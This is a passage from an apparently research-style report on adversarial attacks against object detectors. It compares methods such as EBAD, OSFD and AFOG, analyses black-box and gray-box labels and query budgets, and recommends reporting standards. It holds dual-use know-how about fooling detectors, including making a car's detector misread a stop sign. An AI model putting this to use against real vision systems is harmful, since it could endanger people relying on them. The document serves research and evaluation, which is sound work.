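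The last step does use the target. The attacker builds an image with the balanced weights and tests it. If the target does not report the chosen label, the attacker raises or lowers one weight by a fixed amount, builds a new image and tests that one. They keep the weight that gives the lowest loss on the target, then move on to the next weight. In symbols, they look for

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_v(f_v(x^*(\alpha)),\ y^*)$$

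where $f_v$ is the target and $\mathcal{L}_v$ its loss. Each test of an altered image counts as one query, and the main comparison allows five.

A query attack such as PRFA searches over the pixels of the image, so it needs thousands of queries. EBAD searches over a few weights and uses the surrogates' gradients to change the pixels. With two surrogates, it needs to search only over the ratio between the weights. PGD uses just the sign of the gradient, so doubling both weights has no effect.

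### Three labels for the same method

Cai and colleagues call EBAD black-box because the attacker cannot read the target's parameters or compute gradients through it. They also describe it as combining transfer and query attacks, which makes it a hybrid attack under this report's definitions.

Winter and colleagues label EBAD both black-box and gray-box in the same paper. Their taxonomy cites it first as an example of a black-box attack that uses several surrogates, and shortly afterwards as an example of how gray-box information can make an attack more effective. When they describe their experiments, they call it gray-box because it needs the target's loss value.

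Yahn and colleagues classify EBAD as victim-based, which they equate with white-box, because it runs the target while building the attack and needs access to the target's loss function. These are different kinds of access, since anyone who can upload an image can run the target, but a loss value normally comes from inside the program.

The label also depends on how researchers run the attack. To avoid confusion over EBAD's queries, Winter and colleagues sent them to one of the surrogates, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, and then tested the finished images on other detectors. EBAD never queried DETR in that benchmark, but its images still cut DETR's mAP by 47% to 54% with a budget of 30. In the original experiments, EBAD queried DETR directly, yet both papers would call their DETR result black-box.

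The comparison by Yahn and colleagues seems to have a similar problem. Their results table lists EBAD as a victim-based attack that left DETR with 34.9 mAP. In the text, citing the same source, they say EBAD performed poorly on DETR when transferred from a DETR surrogate to a DETR target. If this is the same experiment, the table reports a transfer result under a label that implies direct access.

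### Can an attacker compute the loss from an ordinary reply?

A web service's normal reply does not contain enough information to calculate the loss that Cai and colleagues define. If it did, EBAD would need only query access, and the case for calling it gray-box would be weaker.

They use each detector's own training loss. Its class term, as Winter and colleagues give it, depends on the probability that the detector assigns to the wanted label. For the stop sign that the attacker wants labelled an umbrella, the term is $-\log \hat{p}(\text{umbrella})$. Suppose a service returns "stop sign, 0.62" and its class probabilities add up to 1. The other classes share the remaining 0.38, but the reply does not include the split. If the umbrella has 0.30, the term is about 1.2. If it has 0.001, the term is about 6.9. The attacker cannot tell these cases apart, although only the first image is close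 to success.

The objectness term is even harder to compute from the detector's output, because it sums an error over every candidate box, including the thousands that the detector never returns. Faster R-CNN's training loss also includes terms for its region proposals, which do not appear in its output.

This was not an obstacle in the experiments, because the instructions that Cai and colleagues published with their code have the user download the detectors and run them locally, where a program can read any internal value. For a related attack on segmentation models, which label every pixel, the user also replaces the model's test function with one that returns the second most likely and the least likely class of each pixel. An ordinary segmentation service would return only the most likely class. The instructions include no such change for detectors, but research code can easily give an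 attacker information that a real service would not return.

However, EBAD may not need the exact loss. It uses the loss only to choose between a few images, so any number that ranks them in roughly the same order would do. An attacker could first check whether an umbrella box has appeared on the sign, which needs only boxes and labels. If none has, they could compare the stop-sign scores. If one weighting leaves the score at 0.58 and another at 0.41, the second looks more promising. Comparing scores would sometimes favor the wrong image, since a falling stop-sign score can also mean that the detector is about to miss the sign altogether instead of labeling it an umbrella.

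If the attacker saw only boxes and labels, they could still tell when the attack had worked but usually could not rank the failed attempts. EBAD would then just be guessing until one attempt succeeded.

The surrogate search attack that succeeded against Google Cloud Vision adjusts its weights in much the same way as EBAD, which is some evidence that the approach works on a real service. However, that attack targeted image labels, not boxes. Cai and colleagues do not report a version of EBAD that uses only the boxes and scores a detector returns. The gray-box label therefore fits EBAD as published, if gray-box includes access to a loss value, but it might not fit a version adapted to a commercial detector.

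### What five queries were worth

Cai and colleagues ran EBAD with and without each of its two refinements, which gives a rare estimate of how much contact with the target helps an attack. They attacked five target detectors, none of which were among the surrogates, using 500 VOC images with two to six objects each. All the detectors were trained on COCO. An attack succeeded if the target gave the chosen object the chosen label.

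| Target and budget | Equal weights, one try | Equal weights at the start, up to five queries | Balanced weights, one try | Balanced weights at the start, up to five queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, 10 | 11.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% | 53.2% |
| DETR, 10 | 5.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 29.0% |
| Average of five targets, 10 | 9.8% | 24.2% | 27.9% | 48.7% |
| RetinaNet, 30 | 17.1% | 47.2% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
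| DETR, 30 | 11.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 58.8% |
| Average of five targets, 30 | 19.1% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 76.1% |

With balanced weights and a budget of 30, up to five queries to the target raised the success rate on DETR from 29.2% to 58.8% and on RetinaNet from 48.8% to 78.9%. At a budget of 10, the rates started lower, but the queries still more than doubled the rate on DETR. On COCO images, the average success rate at a budget of 30 rose similarly, from 31.4% to 57.6%.

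But balancing the weights, which the attacker can do on their own computer without contacting the target, helped just as much as queries. At a budget of 30, balancing alone and five replies from the target alone each raised the average from 19.1% to 48.0%.

Balancing seems to have helped mostly by undoing a problem that the second surrogate created. In another test at a budget of 10, the attack averaged 28.7% on the same five targets using Faster R-CNN alone. Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights cut that to 9.8%, and balancing brought it back to 27.9%. The second surrogate therefore added nothing on average before any queries, but it was useful because it gave the attacker something to vary between queries.

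Increasing the number of surrogates to five, with the same limit of five queries, raised success on DETR at a perturbation budget of 10 from 29.0% to 53.2%. In a separate test, a vanishing attack with five surrogates reduced the mAP of the detector ATSS from 0.54 to 0.00 in 10 queries. Cai and colleagues compare this with the published results for GARSDC and PRFA, which each used well over a thousand queries on the same detector and did not lower its mAP as far. The comparison is loose because they do not give EBAD's perturbation budget for this test, but EBAD used less than a hundredth as many queries. All three papers call their attacks black-box.

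The gain from queries could also come from the loss feedback or from having more attempts, and the experiment does not separate the two. An attacker with no queries gets one image per photograph, while an attacker with five queries gets up to five different images and succeeds if any of them works. Some of these images would work even if the attacker ignored the loss and picked the weights at random.

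A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible size of this effect. If every try on DETR had an independent 29.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five works would be

$$1-(1-0.292)^5 \approx 0.82$$

The tries are not independent, because an attack that fails on a photograph with one weighting will often fail with the next. Blind retries would therefore probably succeed on between 29% and 82% of images. The measured 58.8% falls inside that range, so it does not show that the loss guided the search.

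The earlier context-aware attack used replies only to decide whether to continue, yet its success rate more than doubled with five queries, which suggests that retries can matter a great deal. The method was different and the detector was defended, but the proportional gain was at least as large as EBAD's on DETR.

Cai and colleagues do not report a simple control in which the attacker fixes five sets of weights in advance, tests all five images, and counts a success if any of them works. The difference between that success rate and EBAD's would show how much using the loss helps. Winter and colleagues call EBAD gray-box because it uses the loss, so the result would bear directly on that label. If blind retries did nearly as well, an attacker who sees only boxes and class labels could do almost as much damage.

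Even EBAD's one-try results involve some contact with the target detector. Cai and colleagues randomly choose the object to attack from the target's detections on the clean image, then choose a wrong label that the target did not report anywhere in that image. This sensibly avoids counting an existing object with that label as a success, but it requires a reply from the target that the query count leaves out. An attacker with no access would have to guess which objects the target detects.

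### The case for each usage

The dispute is partly about words, but each usage rests on a view of what matters about an attack. For treating query access as black-box, the argument runs:

1. In software testing, a black-box test feeds inputs to a program and checks the outputs without looking at the code.
2. Cryptographers similarly study attackers who can submit messages to an oracle, a device that answers without revealing its key.
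3. A detector behind an upload form works the same way, since the user sees its answers and not its weights.
4. An attacker who only uses the upload form therefore has black-box access.

This is close to the reasoning of Vassilev and colleagues, who consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces available for normal use. It also explains the metaphor, since people can use a black box without seeing inside it.

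The best objection is that researchers also call transfer attacks black-box, although a transfer attacker has no oracle. The same word then covers an attacker with 4,000 replies and an attacker with none. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having separate names for an attacker who only intercepts encrypted messages and one who can choose messages and see them encrypted. The analogy therefore supports calling query attacks black-box, but it also supports giving transfer attacks their own name, such as "no-box", which some papers on classifiers already use.

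Cai and colleagues leave a zero-query attack out of their main comparison because it works in a different setting, although both papers describe their attacks as black-box. In the supplement, they write that it performs worse than the context-aware attack with three to five queries. Yet at a budget of 20 on VOC, they list higher rates for the zero-query attack on all three targets where both have results: 44.0% against 35.2% on RetinaNet, 51.4% against 38.4% on Libra R-CNN and 53.4% against 51.6% on FoveaBox. They took the zero-query figures from the original paper, so the test conditions may differ.

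Zhang and colleagues draw the line at the first reply instead. Their argument for calling query attacks gray-box can be set out like this:

1. A black-box attacker should know nothing about the target beyond what is public.
2. Every reply to a query reveals something about how the target behaves.
3. Enough replies let an attacker adapt the attack to that target, or even train a copy of it.
4. A query attacker therefore has partial knowledge, which is what gray-box means.

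Replies plainly carry useful information, and EBAD's results support this even if the loss turns out to be unimportant. An attacker who learns only that the attack has not yet worked still knows to try something else.

This definition handles transfer attackers poorly. It assumes they have no partial knowledge of the target, but they often hold a surrogate trained on the target's own data, which can help more than a few query responses. If partial knowledge makes an attack gray-box, most published transfer attacks on detectors are gray-box too, and very few attacks remain black-box. Observing what a detector does is also different from knowing how it works, since an attacker can send a thousand queries without learning any of its weights.

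The usage of Yahn and colleagues depends on whether the attacker ran the target at all:

1. An attack fitted to a particular detector should do better on it than an attack built without it.
2. Running the detector while building the attack lets the attacker fit the attack to it.
3. EBAD runs the target and adjusts its weights in response.
4. EBAD therefore belongs with the attacks that use the target, not with those that use only surrogates.

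Yahn and colleagues do not spell out every step, but this is the most natural reading of their two categories. It is a sound argument for separating EBAD from pure transfer attacks, because in a results table that mixed the two, EBAD would get credit for help that the transfer attacks did not have.

That does not make EBAD white-box. Running a detector does not give an attacker gradients through it, and in the PRFA experiments, attacks that used gradients did far more damage than attacks that used thousands of queries. Calling both kinds of attacker white-box would hide that difference.

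The victim-based and surrogate-based categories are also hard to apply consistently. Yahn and colleagues list an attack called OATB as victim-based, although its paper's title describes it as transfer-based and black-box. They introduce TOG, UEA, RAP and DAG as surrogate-based attacks and call them victim-based in the same paragraph. This may be partly because the same method can be used with different levels of access. TOG is a white-box attack when the attacker tests the image on the detector that supplied the gradients, but a transfer attack when they test it on another detector.

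Of the three usages, the oracle sense fits the word "black-box" best. It matches the metaphor and the usage in other fields, and four of the six definitions count an attacker who reads scores as black-box in this sense. Cai and colleagues therefore label EBAD correctly in this sense, if a loss value counts as an ordinary reply. But the label leaves out the five queries, the loss value and the surrogates that shared the target's training data, and a reader needs to know about all three to judge what the attack achieved.

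## Which results can be compared

Two attacks may share a label even though the attackers could see and use very different things, so a fair comparison has to start from what each attacker had available. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) developed a scheme for this in *SoK*, based on a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. With a few changes, it also works for detectors.

### Describing access without a label

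The scheme has four parts. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image. The second is whether the target returns only the top label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of every class. The third is how closely the attacker's own data matches the target's training data, and the fourth is whether the attacker has enough of it to train a useful model.

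An attacker who downloads a pretrained model needs no data. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having none, and judge the match by comparing the downloaded model's training data with the target's. An attacker who uses one COCO-trained detector to attack another therefore counts as having a complete match.

Sorting the attacks this way also exposed gaps in the research. Only one of the 164, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for a service that returns scores for the top few classes, as most real services do. None was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, such as a large collection of street photographs when the target was trained on private ones.

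An attacker querying a detector may see anything from its raw candidate boxes to only the behaviour of the car that uses it. The number of queries also matters, because 4,000 queries give an attacker much more access than five. The table describes four attacks in these terms, each against a particular target. None of the four requires attackers to have their own training data.

| | PRFA on GFL | GARSDC on GFL | EBAD on DETR | OSFD on DETR |
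|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries before the final image | Up to 4,000 | Up to 4,000 | Up to 5 | None |
| Reply | Boxes and class scores | Boxes and class scores | Loss value | None |
| Pretrained surrogates | None | Faster R-CNN and SSD | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | One, such as Faster R-CNN |
| Match between the surrogates' training data and the target's | – | Apparently complete | Complete | Complete |

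Papers describe all four of these attacks as black-box.

### When one setting dominates another

One access setting dominates another if it gives the attacker everything the other does and something more. GARSDC's setting dominates PRFA's because both attackers get the same replies and the same number of queries, but only GARSDC has surrogates.

Suppose setting A dominates setting B. A method designed for A reaches a success rate of $s_A$, and a method designed for B reaches $s_B$, with the same target, goal, images and perturbation budget. As with white-box access earlier, the attacker with more help can always ignore it, so the best possible success rates satisfy

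$$S^*_A \ge S^*_B \ge s_B$$

If $s_B$ is higher than $s_A$, the method with less access is better in both settings, because it would do at least as well with the extra access. If $s_A$ is higher, the method with more access may be better, or its score may be higher only because of the extra access. Only a test with equal access can distinguish these explanations.

In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD outperformed EBAD with less access. OSFD removed 93.4% of DETR's mAP using one surrogate, while EBAD removed about half using that surrogate and a second one. The comparison is limited because the attacks have different goals. OSFD is designed to cause any error, which mAP measures well, while EBAD is designed to produce one chosen wrong label. The benchmark therefore shows that OSFD is better at lowering mAP, but not which attack would be better at making a detector label a stop sign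 as an umbrella.

Often neither setting gives the attacker everything the other does. PRFA makes thousands of queries without a surrogate, while OSFD makes none but has a good surrogate. Which is the greater threat depends on the situation. Against a web service with private training data and its own classes, a matching surrogate may be hard to find, but 4,000 queries would cost about $10 at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. Against a car that runs an unchanged public detector, queries are impractical, but the surrogate is a free download. A paper that ranks the two attacks has to state which of these situations the ranking applies to.

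### Does more information help?

Published attacks may be far from the best possible, so Suya and colleagues tested whether extra information helps in practice.

Suya and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only the top label and its score and wants the classifier to output one particular wrong label. This is difficult because the classifier's reply usually doesn't include that label at first. The existing attack, a version of NES, therefore starts from a different photograph that already has the wanted label and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping that label on top. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to do the same, and with up to 100,000 queries it clearly beat NES.

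SignFlip, which uses only the label and not the score, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts, although its attacker had strictly less information.

Scores can still be useful despite this result. Suya and colleagues also report that the best label-only attack succeeds on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see the scores of every class almost always succeed. The result is more likely due to a lack of work on attacks that see only some of the scores. A detector paper whose attack uses confidence scores should therefore also compare it with the best attack that does not. If the score-based attack loses, it does not yet make good use of the scores.

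### Giving the weaker attack the same help

ODS-RGF is a query attack on image classifiers that uses surrogate models to choose which directions to test. In the original paper, it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. The ODS-RGF attacker therefore had everything available to the Square Attack attacker, plus the surrogates.

Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates and called the result Hybrid-Square. The attacker first builds an adversarial example on the surrogates and tries it on the target, then runs Square Attack on that image only if the example fails.

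| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed 46% fewer queries than plain Square Attack, but only ODS-RGF used surrogate models in that comparison. With the same surrogates, Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded slightly more often. This baseline was available at the time, because a paper led by Suya had published a similar combination of attack and surrogates before ODS-RGF appeared.

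The average of 117 also hints at where the success came from. Suppose a share $p$ of the images fool the target at the first try, at a cost of one query each, and the rest cost as much as they did for plain Square Attack. Then

$$p + (1-p)\times 2{,}317 = 117$$

which gives a $p$ of about 95%. On this rough estimate, Square Attack had to do any work on only one image in twenty, and the surrogates dealt with the others before the target had given any useful reply.

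GARSDC's lead over PRFA shrinks similarly, because much of it comes from starting with a perturbation made on a surrogate. In an ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time), Liang and colleagues gave both attacks the same starting perturbation from a single surrogate. The gap between the attacks' mAP scores fell from 0.15 to 0.03 on GFL, and they tied on YOLOX.

The ablation contains another useful baseline, PRFA with GARSDC's objective of creating false detections as well as removing true ones. Without a surrogate, this version of PRFA brought YOLOX down to 0.28, lower than the 0.31 that GARSDC reached with one surrogate. GARSDC did better only with both surrogates, and Liang and colleagues do not report PRFA with both. PRFA searches from a single starting point, but an attacker could use two queries to test the perturbation from each surrogate and keep the better one.

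### Equal iterations or equal time

Attacks can differ in running time as well as in access to the target. Papers on transfer attacks usually run every attack for the same number of iterations on the surrogate, often ten when any wrong label counts as success. Suya and colleagues argue against comparing attacks this way, because an attacker cares about success within the time available, and one iteration of a complicated attack can take many times longer than one of a simple attack.

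They tested 11 transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. The attacks again had to produce a chosen wrong label. At equal iterations, an attack called MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another called SMI-FGSM. At equal time it did better, because it runs nearly twice as fast. At 40 iterations, the usual limit for this kind of test, MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20%. It rose to nearly 80% when the attack ran for longer, and that longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of a slower attack, Admix-FGSM.

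Running an attack for more iterations does not always make it more successful. Against an adversarially trained classifier, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten iterations, although its loss on the surrogates kept improving for the attacker. An attacker with no access to the target cannot tell when that peak occurs, and cannot rely on success against the surrogates to decide when to stop, because the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before they reached their best results on the target.

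The ranking of query attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use only the target's top label. BayesOpt chooses each query with a statistical model of the replies so far, and RayS uses a simple search. BayesOpt succeeded more often when few queries were allowed, but RayS did much better for the same computing time because BayesOpt's model is slow to update. An attacker who pays per query might therefore choose BayesOpt, while one who can query the target freely on their own machine, but can't inspect it, would probably choose RayS.

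Detector attacks differ in speed by similar factors. Winter and colleagues measured an average of 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA on the same graphics card. An attacker could run EBAD almost five times, perhaps with different surrogates, in the time CAA takes for one image.

Time is also an imperfect measure. It depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, and it can leave out preparation. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced UEA, an attack that takes 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 for DAG. UEA is so fast because it trains a neural network in advance, on about 5,000 images, to produce the perturbations. The 0.01 seconds is therefore misleading for someone with a single photograph, though someone altering every frame of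 a video would soon save more time than the training took.

### AFOG's results on DETR

These problems occur together in the paper that introduced AFOG. Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven other attacks on two transformer detectors, taking the results for the other attacks from earlier papers. Copying results is reasonable because many papers on detector attacks come without code, and the code that does exist often needs incompatible software, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. But the copied results were still obtained under the conditions used in the earlier papers.

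The table gives some of the results for DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, with the budgets converted to steps out of 255.

| Attack | Category given by Yahn and colleagues | Budget | DETR's mAP after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFOG | Victim-based | 8 | 4.1 |
| GARSDC | Surrogate-based | 13 | 6.0 |
| GHFD | Surrogate-based | 16 | 12.7 |
| RAP | Surrogate-based | 16 | 24.7 |
| DAG | Surrogate-based | 16 | 28.6 |
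| EBAD | Victim-based | 10 | 34.9 |

AFOG computes gradients through DETR itself. GHFD, which distorts a detector's internal features, builds its images on Faster R-CNN and never uses DETR's gradients. AFOG has the advantage of much more access, but GHFD has twice the perturbation budget, so the gap between 4.1 and 12.7 cannot show which method is better.

The paper's headline figure has the same problem. Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG improves on the next strongest attack by 82.7% on a detector with a Swin backbone. The next strongest attack is GHFD, which leaves that detector with an mAP of 42.3, while AFOG leaves it with 7.3:

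$$\frac{42.3 - 7.3}{42.3} \approx 82.7\%$$

This percentage compares a white-box attack with a transfer attack. Almost any competent white-box attack would show a large improvement on the same terms.

The paper's test of AFOG with and without its attention map is a better measure of the map's effect, because both versions had the same access to the model. The map improved results by up to 30.6%. If DETR matched the earlier average of 15.1%, the attack without the map would have left it with an mAP of about 4.8 instead of 4.1. The map seems to help, but most of AFOG's advantage over the transfer attacks probably comes from access to DETR's gradients.

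GARSDC's row is hard to interpret for another reason. Yahn and colleagues list it as surrogate-based with more than 3,000 iterations, although those iterations are mostly queries to the target. In the main text of the GARSDC paper, Liang and colleagues use DETR only to test how well the starting perturbations transfer, and they computed those in 20 steps on other detectors, before any queries. If the 6.0 comes from that test, it is a transfer result and the 3,000 iterations don't apply to it. If it comes from the full attack, the iteration count is right but the category is wrong. The difference matters because a transfer attack within two points of a white-box one would be remarkable.

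The 4.1 is still useful to somebody who runs a public version of DETR, because an attacker could download the same weights. But it is little help in comparing AFOG with attacks that don't need the weights.

### One attack, two kinds of access

Yahn and colleagues also compare AFOG with attacks on older detectors. In that table, DAG leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 3.56 and SSD300, a one-stage detector, with 64.0. The 3.56 is a white-box result, but the 64.0 comes from images built on Faster R-CNN and then transferred to SSD300. DAG can't run on SSD300 directly because it needs region proposals, which SSD300 does not have. The higher mAP therefore doesn't show that SSD300 resists DAG well.

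The two numbers also come from different papers. The 3.56 matches the result from Chow and colleagues, and the 64.0 matches the result from Wei and colleagues, who used a different SSD300 that scored lower on clean images. Yahn and colleagues list both beside the clean scores from Chow and colleagues. They did the same with UEA, which also uses Faster R-CNN to build its images.

| Source of the SSD300 figures | No attack | After DAG | After UEA |
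|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 68 | 64 | 20 |
| Chow and colleagues | 76.11 | 75.15 | 47.08 |
| Yahn and colleagues | 76.11 | 64.0 | 20.0 |

DAG lowered SSD300's score by four points in one of the two original experiments and by one point in the other, but in the combined table the drop appears to be 12 points. UEA lowered the score by 48 points in one experiment and 29 in the other, but in the combined table the drop appears to be 56 points.

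UEA's row for Faster R-CNN combines results from two different experiments. The mAP of 5.0 matches the result from Wei and colleagues, but the running time and distortion match those from Chow and colleagues, who measured an mAP of 18.07 under the same attack. Chow and colleagues attribute their weaker result to image size, because UEA produces images of 300 by 300 pixels and their Faster R-CNN enlarged them to 600 by 600.

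AFOG's comparison with TOG in the same table is much sounder. Both attacks compute gradients through the detector they attack and have a budget of 0.031. TOG does better on YOLOv3, reducing mAP to 0.56, against 2.28 for AFOG. AFOG does slightly better on SSD300, with 0.50 against 0.86, and on Faster R-CNN, with 2.38 against 2.64. With every score this close to zero, the test hardly shows which attack is stronger. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests for this reason, such as using smaller budgets, requiring the attack to produce a specific wrong label, or attacking adversarially trained models.

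DAG's two scores show that whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on both the attack and the target, and the same is true of TOG. When Chow and colleagues tested TOG on SSD300, the detector's mAP was 0.86 with attack images built on SSD300, 58.00 with images built on the larger SSD512, and 75.80 with images built on Faster R-CNN. A table entry for "TOG on SSD300" could be any of these numbers if the table doesn't name the model used to build the images.

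Some surveys label whole attacks rather than individual results. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, label DAG white-box, gray-box and black-box. They add the gray-box label when an attack transfers to another backbone, training set or image size, and the black-box label when it transfers to another kind of detector. The three labels are accurate for DAG as a method, but readers can't tell from them what access the attacker had when a particular score was measured.

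Results are clearer when a paper names three detectors: the one used to compute gradients, the one queried during the attack, and the one used for the final test. Winter and colleagues draw this distinction in their benchmark. A result is white-box if the detector in the final test also supplied the gradients, and it comes from a query or hybrid attack if that detector was only queried. EBAD's DETR score in the benchmark is a transfer result because EBAD queried a surrogate and never queried DETR.

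### Equal access is not enough

Two attacks with identical access can still be hard to compare, because their authors may have measured different things. Perturbation budgets are a common source of confusion. As noted earlier, Winter and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ limits the whole change in EBAD but only each step in CAA. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $T$ is the number of steps, the two meanings are

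$$\|x_T - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x_{t+1} - x_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ can mean the limit on the total change to a pixel value or the limit on the change at each step. If it limits each step, the total change after $T$ steps is only guaranteed to be at most $T\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 2 and ten steps, a pixel value could move by 2 under the first meaning and by 20 under the second. An attack with a smaller reported $\epsilon$ may therefore change the image more than one with a larger $\epsilon$.

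The largest change to any pixel value, even when reported accurately, is a poor guide to what people see. When Winter and colleagues built OSFD on YOLOv3, it changed no pixel value by more than 7, while EBAD could change values by up to 10, so OSFD was the subtler attack by the usual L-infinity measure. But OSFD was more visible as measured by average perceptual distance from the original, which was 0.19 compared with 0.11 for EBAD. Winter and colleagues found that the L2 measure, which adds up the squared changes over all the pixels, agreed better with perceptual distance.

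Success rates are at least as inconsistent. ASC, which hides objects by altering pixels along their outlines, defines an object as still detected only if its box has an IoU above 0.5 and a score above a threshold that varies between detectors. An attack that lowers the stop sign's score from 0.62 to 0.45 therefore succeeds on a detector with a threshold of 0.50 but fails on one with a threshold of 0.30. ShiftAttack, which pushes boxes off their objects, requires that the correct box be gone and that a misplaced box with the same label remain. If the stop sign disappears completely, the attack is a success by ASC's definition but a failure by ShiftAttack's.

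For fabrication attacks, Chow and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector returns more objects than before. In the street photograph, one extra false object is enough. But an attack that replaced the person, the car and the stop sign with three false objects would count as a failure, because the detector would still return three objects.

The same detector can have very different scores on clean images in different papers. DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone has an mAP of 42.1 in the AFOG paper, 62.3 in the tests of OSFD by Ding and colleagues, and 80.3 in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. These papers use different images, and some average over stricter IoU thresholds than others. An attack that lowers DETR's mAP to 20 would remove about half of its score in the AFOG paper but three quarters in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

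Papers also choose their test images differently. According to Nguyen and colleagues, some use a full public dataset, some use part of one and some use private images. The experiments described earlier include images with exactly one detected object and images with two to six, and a crowded image gives an attacker more to do. A small sample adds chance variation as well. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

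$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images, the standard error of its success rate is 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If two papers each test one attack on their own 100 images, a ten-point gap between the attacks could be due to chance. Running both attacks on the same images reduces this problem, because an unusually easy image then helps both.

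### What a paper should state

Many of these problems would disappear if papers reported how success grows with the number of queries, starting from zero. Success at zero queries is the share of images on which the attacker's first submission fools the target, before the attacker has used any reply. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack fooled one classifier on about 35% of images before its search began, using only the original image with random noise added.

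Suppose one hybrid attack on a detector succeeds on 50% of images at zero queries and on 60% after 4,000, while another goes from 5% to 60%. Both reach 60%, but the first gets most of its success from its surrogates and the second from the target's replies, so only the second would lose most of its success if the service blocked repeated queries. A full curve of success rate against number of queries shows this difference and lets readers choose the query limit that fits their situation. The earlier EBAD comparison of one try with five gives only the two ends of such a curve.

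A paper on detector attacks should therefore state:

- which detectors supplied gradients, answered queries and received the final test, with the exact weights, training data and image size of each;
- everything the target returned, including loss values and any reply to the clean image;
- the success rate at zero queries and the curve of success against queries up to the limit, with failed attempts and preparation included;
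- the largest change to any pixel value in the finished image, along with a perceptual distance;
- the rule for counting a success, with its IoU and confidence thresholds, and the detector's score on the same images without an attack;
- how many images the authors used and how they chose them;
- the running time and hardware, including any training done in advance;
- the result of at least one older attack with the same access, budget and images.

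## What a claim of transferability has to show

A paper that reports a transferable attack is making a claim about detectors that the attacker did not use to build it. Write $S$ for the surrogates, $T$ for the target, $x$ for the clean test images and $x'$ for the altered ones. The claim is that

$$x' = A(x;\ S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\frac{\text{mAP}_T(x')}{\text{mAP}_T(x)} \ge d$$

where $A$ is the attack and $d$ is the reported drop, as a share of the target's clean score.

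$T$ does not appear in the first formula, so the attacker would have produced the same images if the target had been another detector or had never existed. Readers can test a claim of transferability by asking whether anything about the attack images would have to change if the experiment used a different target.

The second formula covers damage of any kind. A paper that claims an attack produces a chosen wrong label has to report the share of images in which the target detector gives that label.

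### How information from the target gets in

If the target detector is also one of the surrogates, the attacker has its gradients and the result is white-box. Papers usually say which detectors were surrogates, but they often list surrogates and unseen detectors in one table, and an average over the whole table mixes white-box and transfer results.

Choosing an attack by its results on the target is harder to spot. Suppose a team trains 20 patches, each of which would hide the stop sign from the target in 30% of photographs, and tests each patch on a different set of 100 photographs. The standard error of each measured rate is about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average by chance alone. A paper that reports only that patch overstates its success by about nine points. Testing the chosen patch on new photographs removes this bias. But if the patches differ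 in how well they work, the team has still used the target's responses to pick a good one. To avoid that too, the team has to choose the patch by its results on a different detector. The same applies to choosing the step size, the number of iterations and the surrogate.

Several attempts can also pass for one. EBAD and the context-aware attack both did much better when the attacker could try up to five images, as described earlier. With video, this can happen by accident. Suppose a detector misses a normal stop sign in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 60 frames is

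$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

A rule that counts any missed frame as a success would give a blank sticker a success rate of 95%.

In EBAD's tests, the object to attack came from the target's own detections. Checking the target's output on the clean photographs is reasonable, since an attack should get no credit for hiding a sign that the detector had already missed, but the check can wait until the attack images are finished. The attacker can choose objects from human labels and build every image, and the scorer can then leave out objects that the target missed in the clean photographs. That way, the target's output affects which images count without affecting their content.

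Shared training data and shared backbones can help an attacker who never sees the target's outputs. If the attacker picks a ResNet-50 surrogate because the target has a ResNet-50, the attack uses knowledge of the target, and a different target would have led to a different attack. If the backbones match by coincidence, the experiment passes the check, but the result still describes two similar detectors. Either way, readers need to know what the surrogate and target have in common.

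### Seven detectors and four attacks

Winter and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark contains both white-box and transfer results. It tests seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test photographs. The four attacks are CAA (context-aware attack), EBAD, OSFD and PhantomSponges. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image so that a YOLO detector reports objects that do not exist.

The table gives the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. Bold figures are for detectors whose gradients the attack used.

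| Attack | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | FCOS (ResNet-50) | DETR (ResNet-50) | Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | YOLOX (CSPNet) | DINO (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP, before any attack | 75.8 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| CAA, strength 10 | **83.8** | **89.0** | 17.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| CAA, strength 30 | **92.1** | **95.7** | 41.2 | 54.7 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
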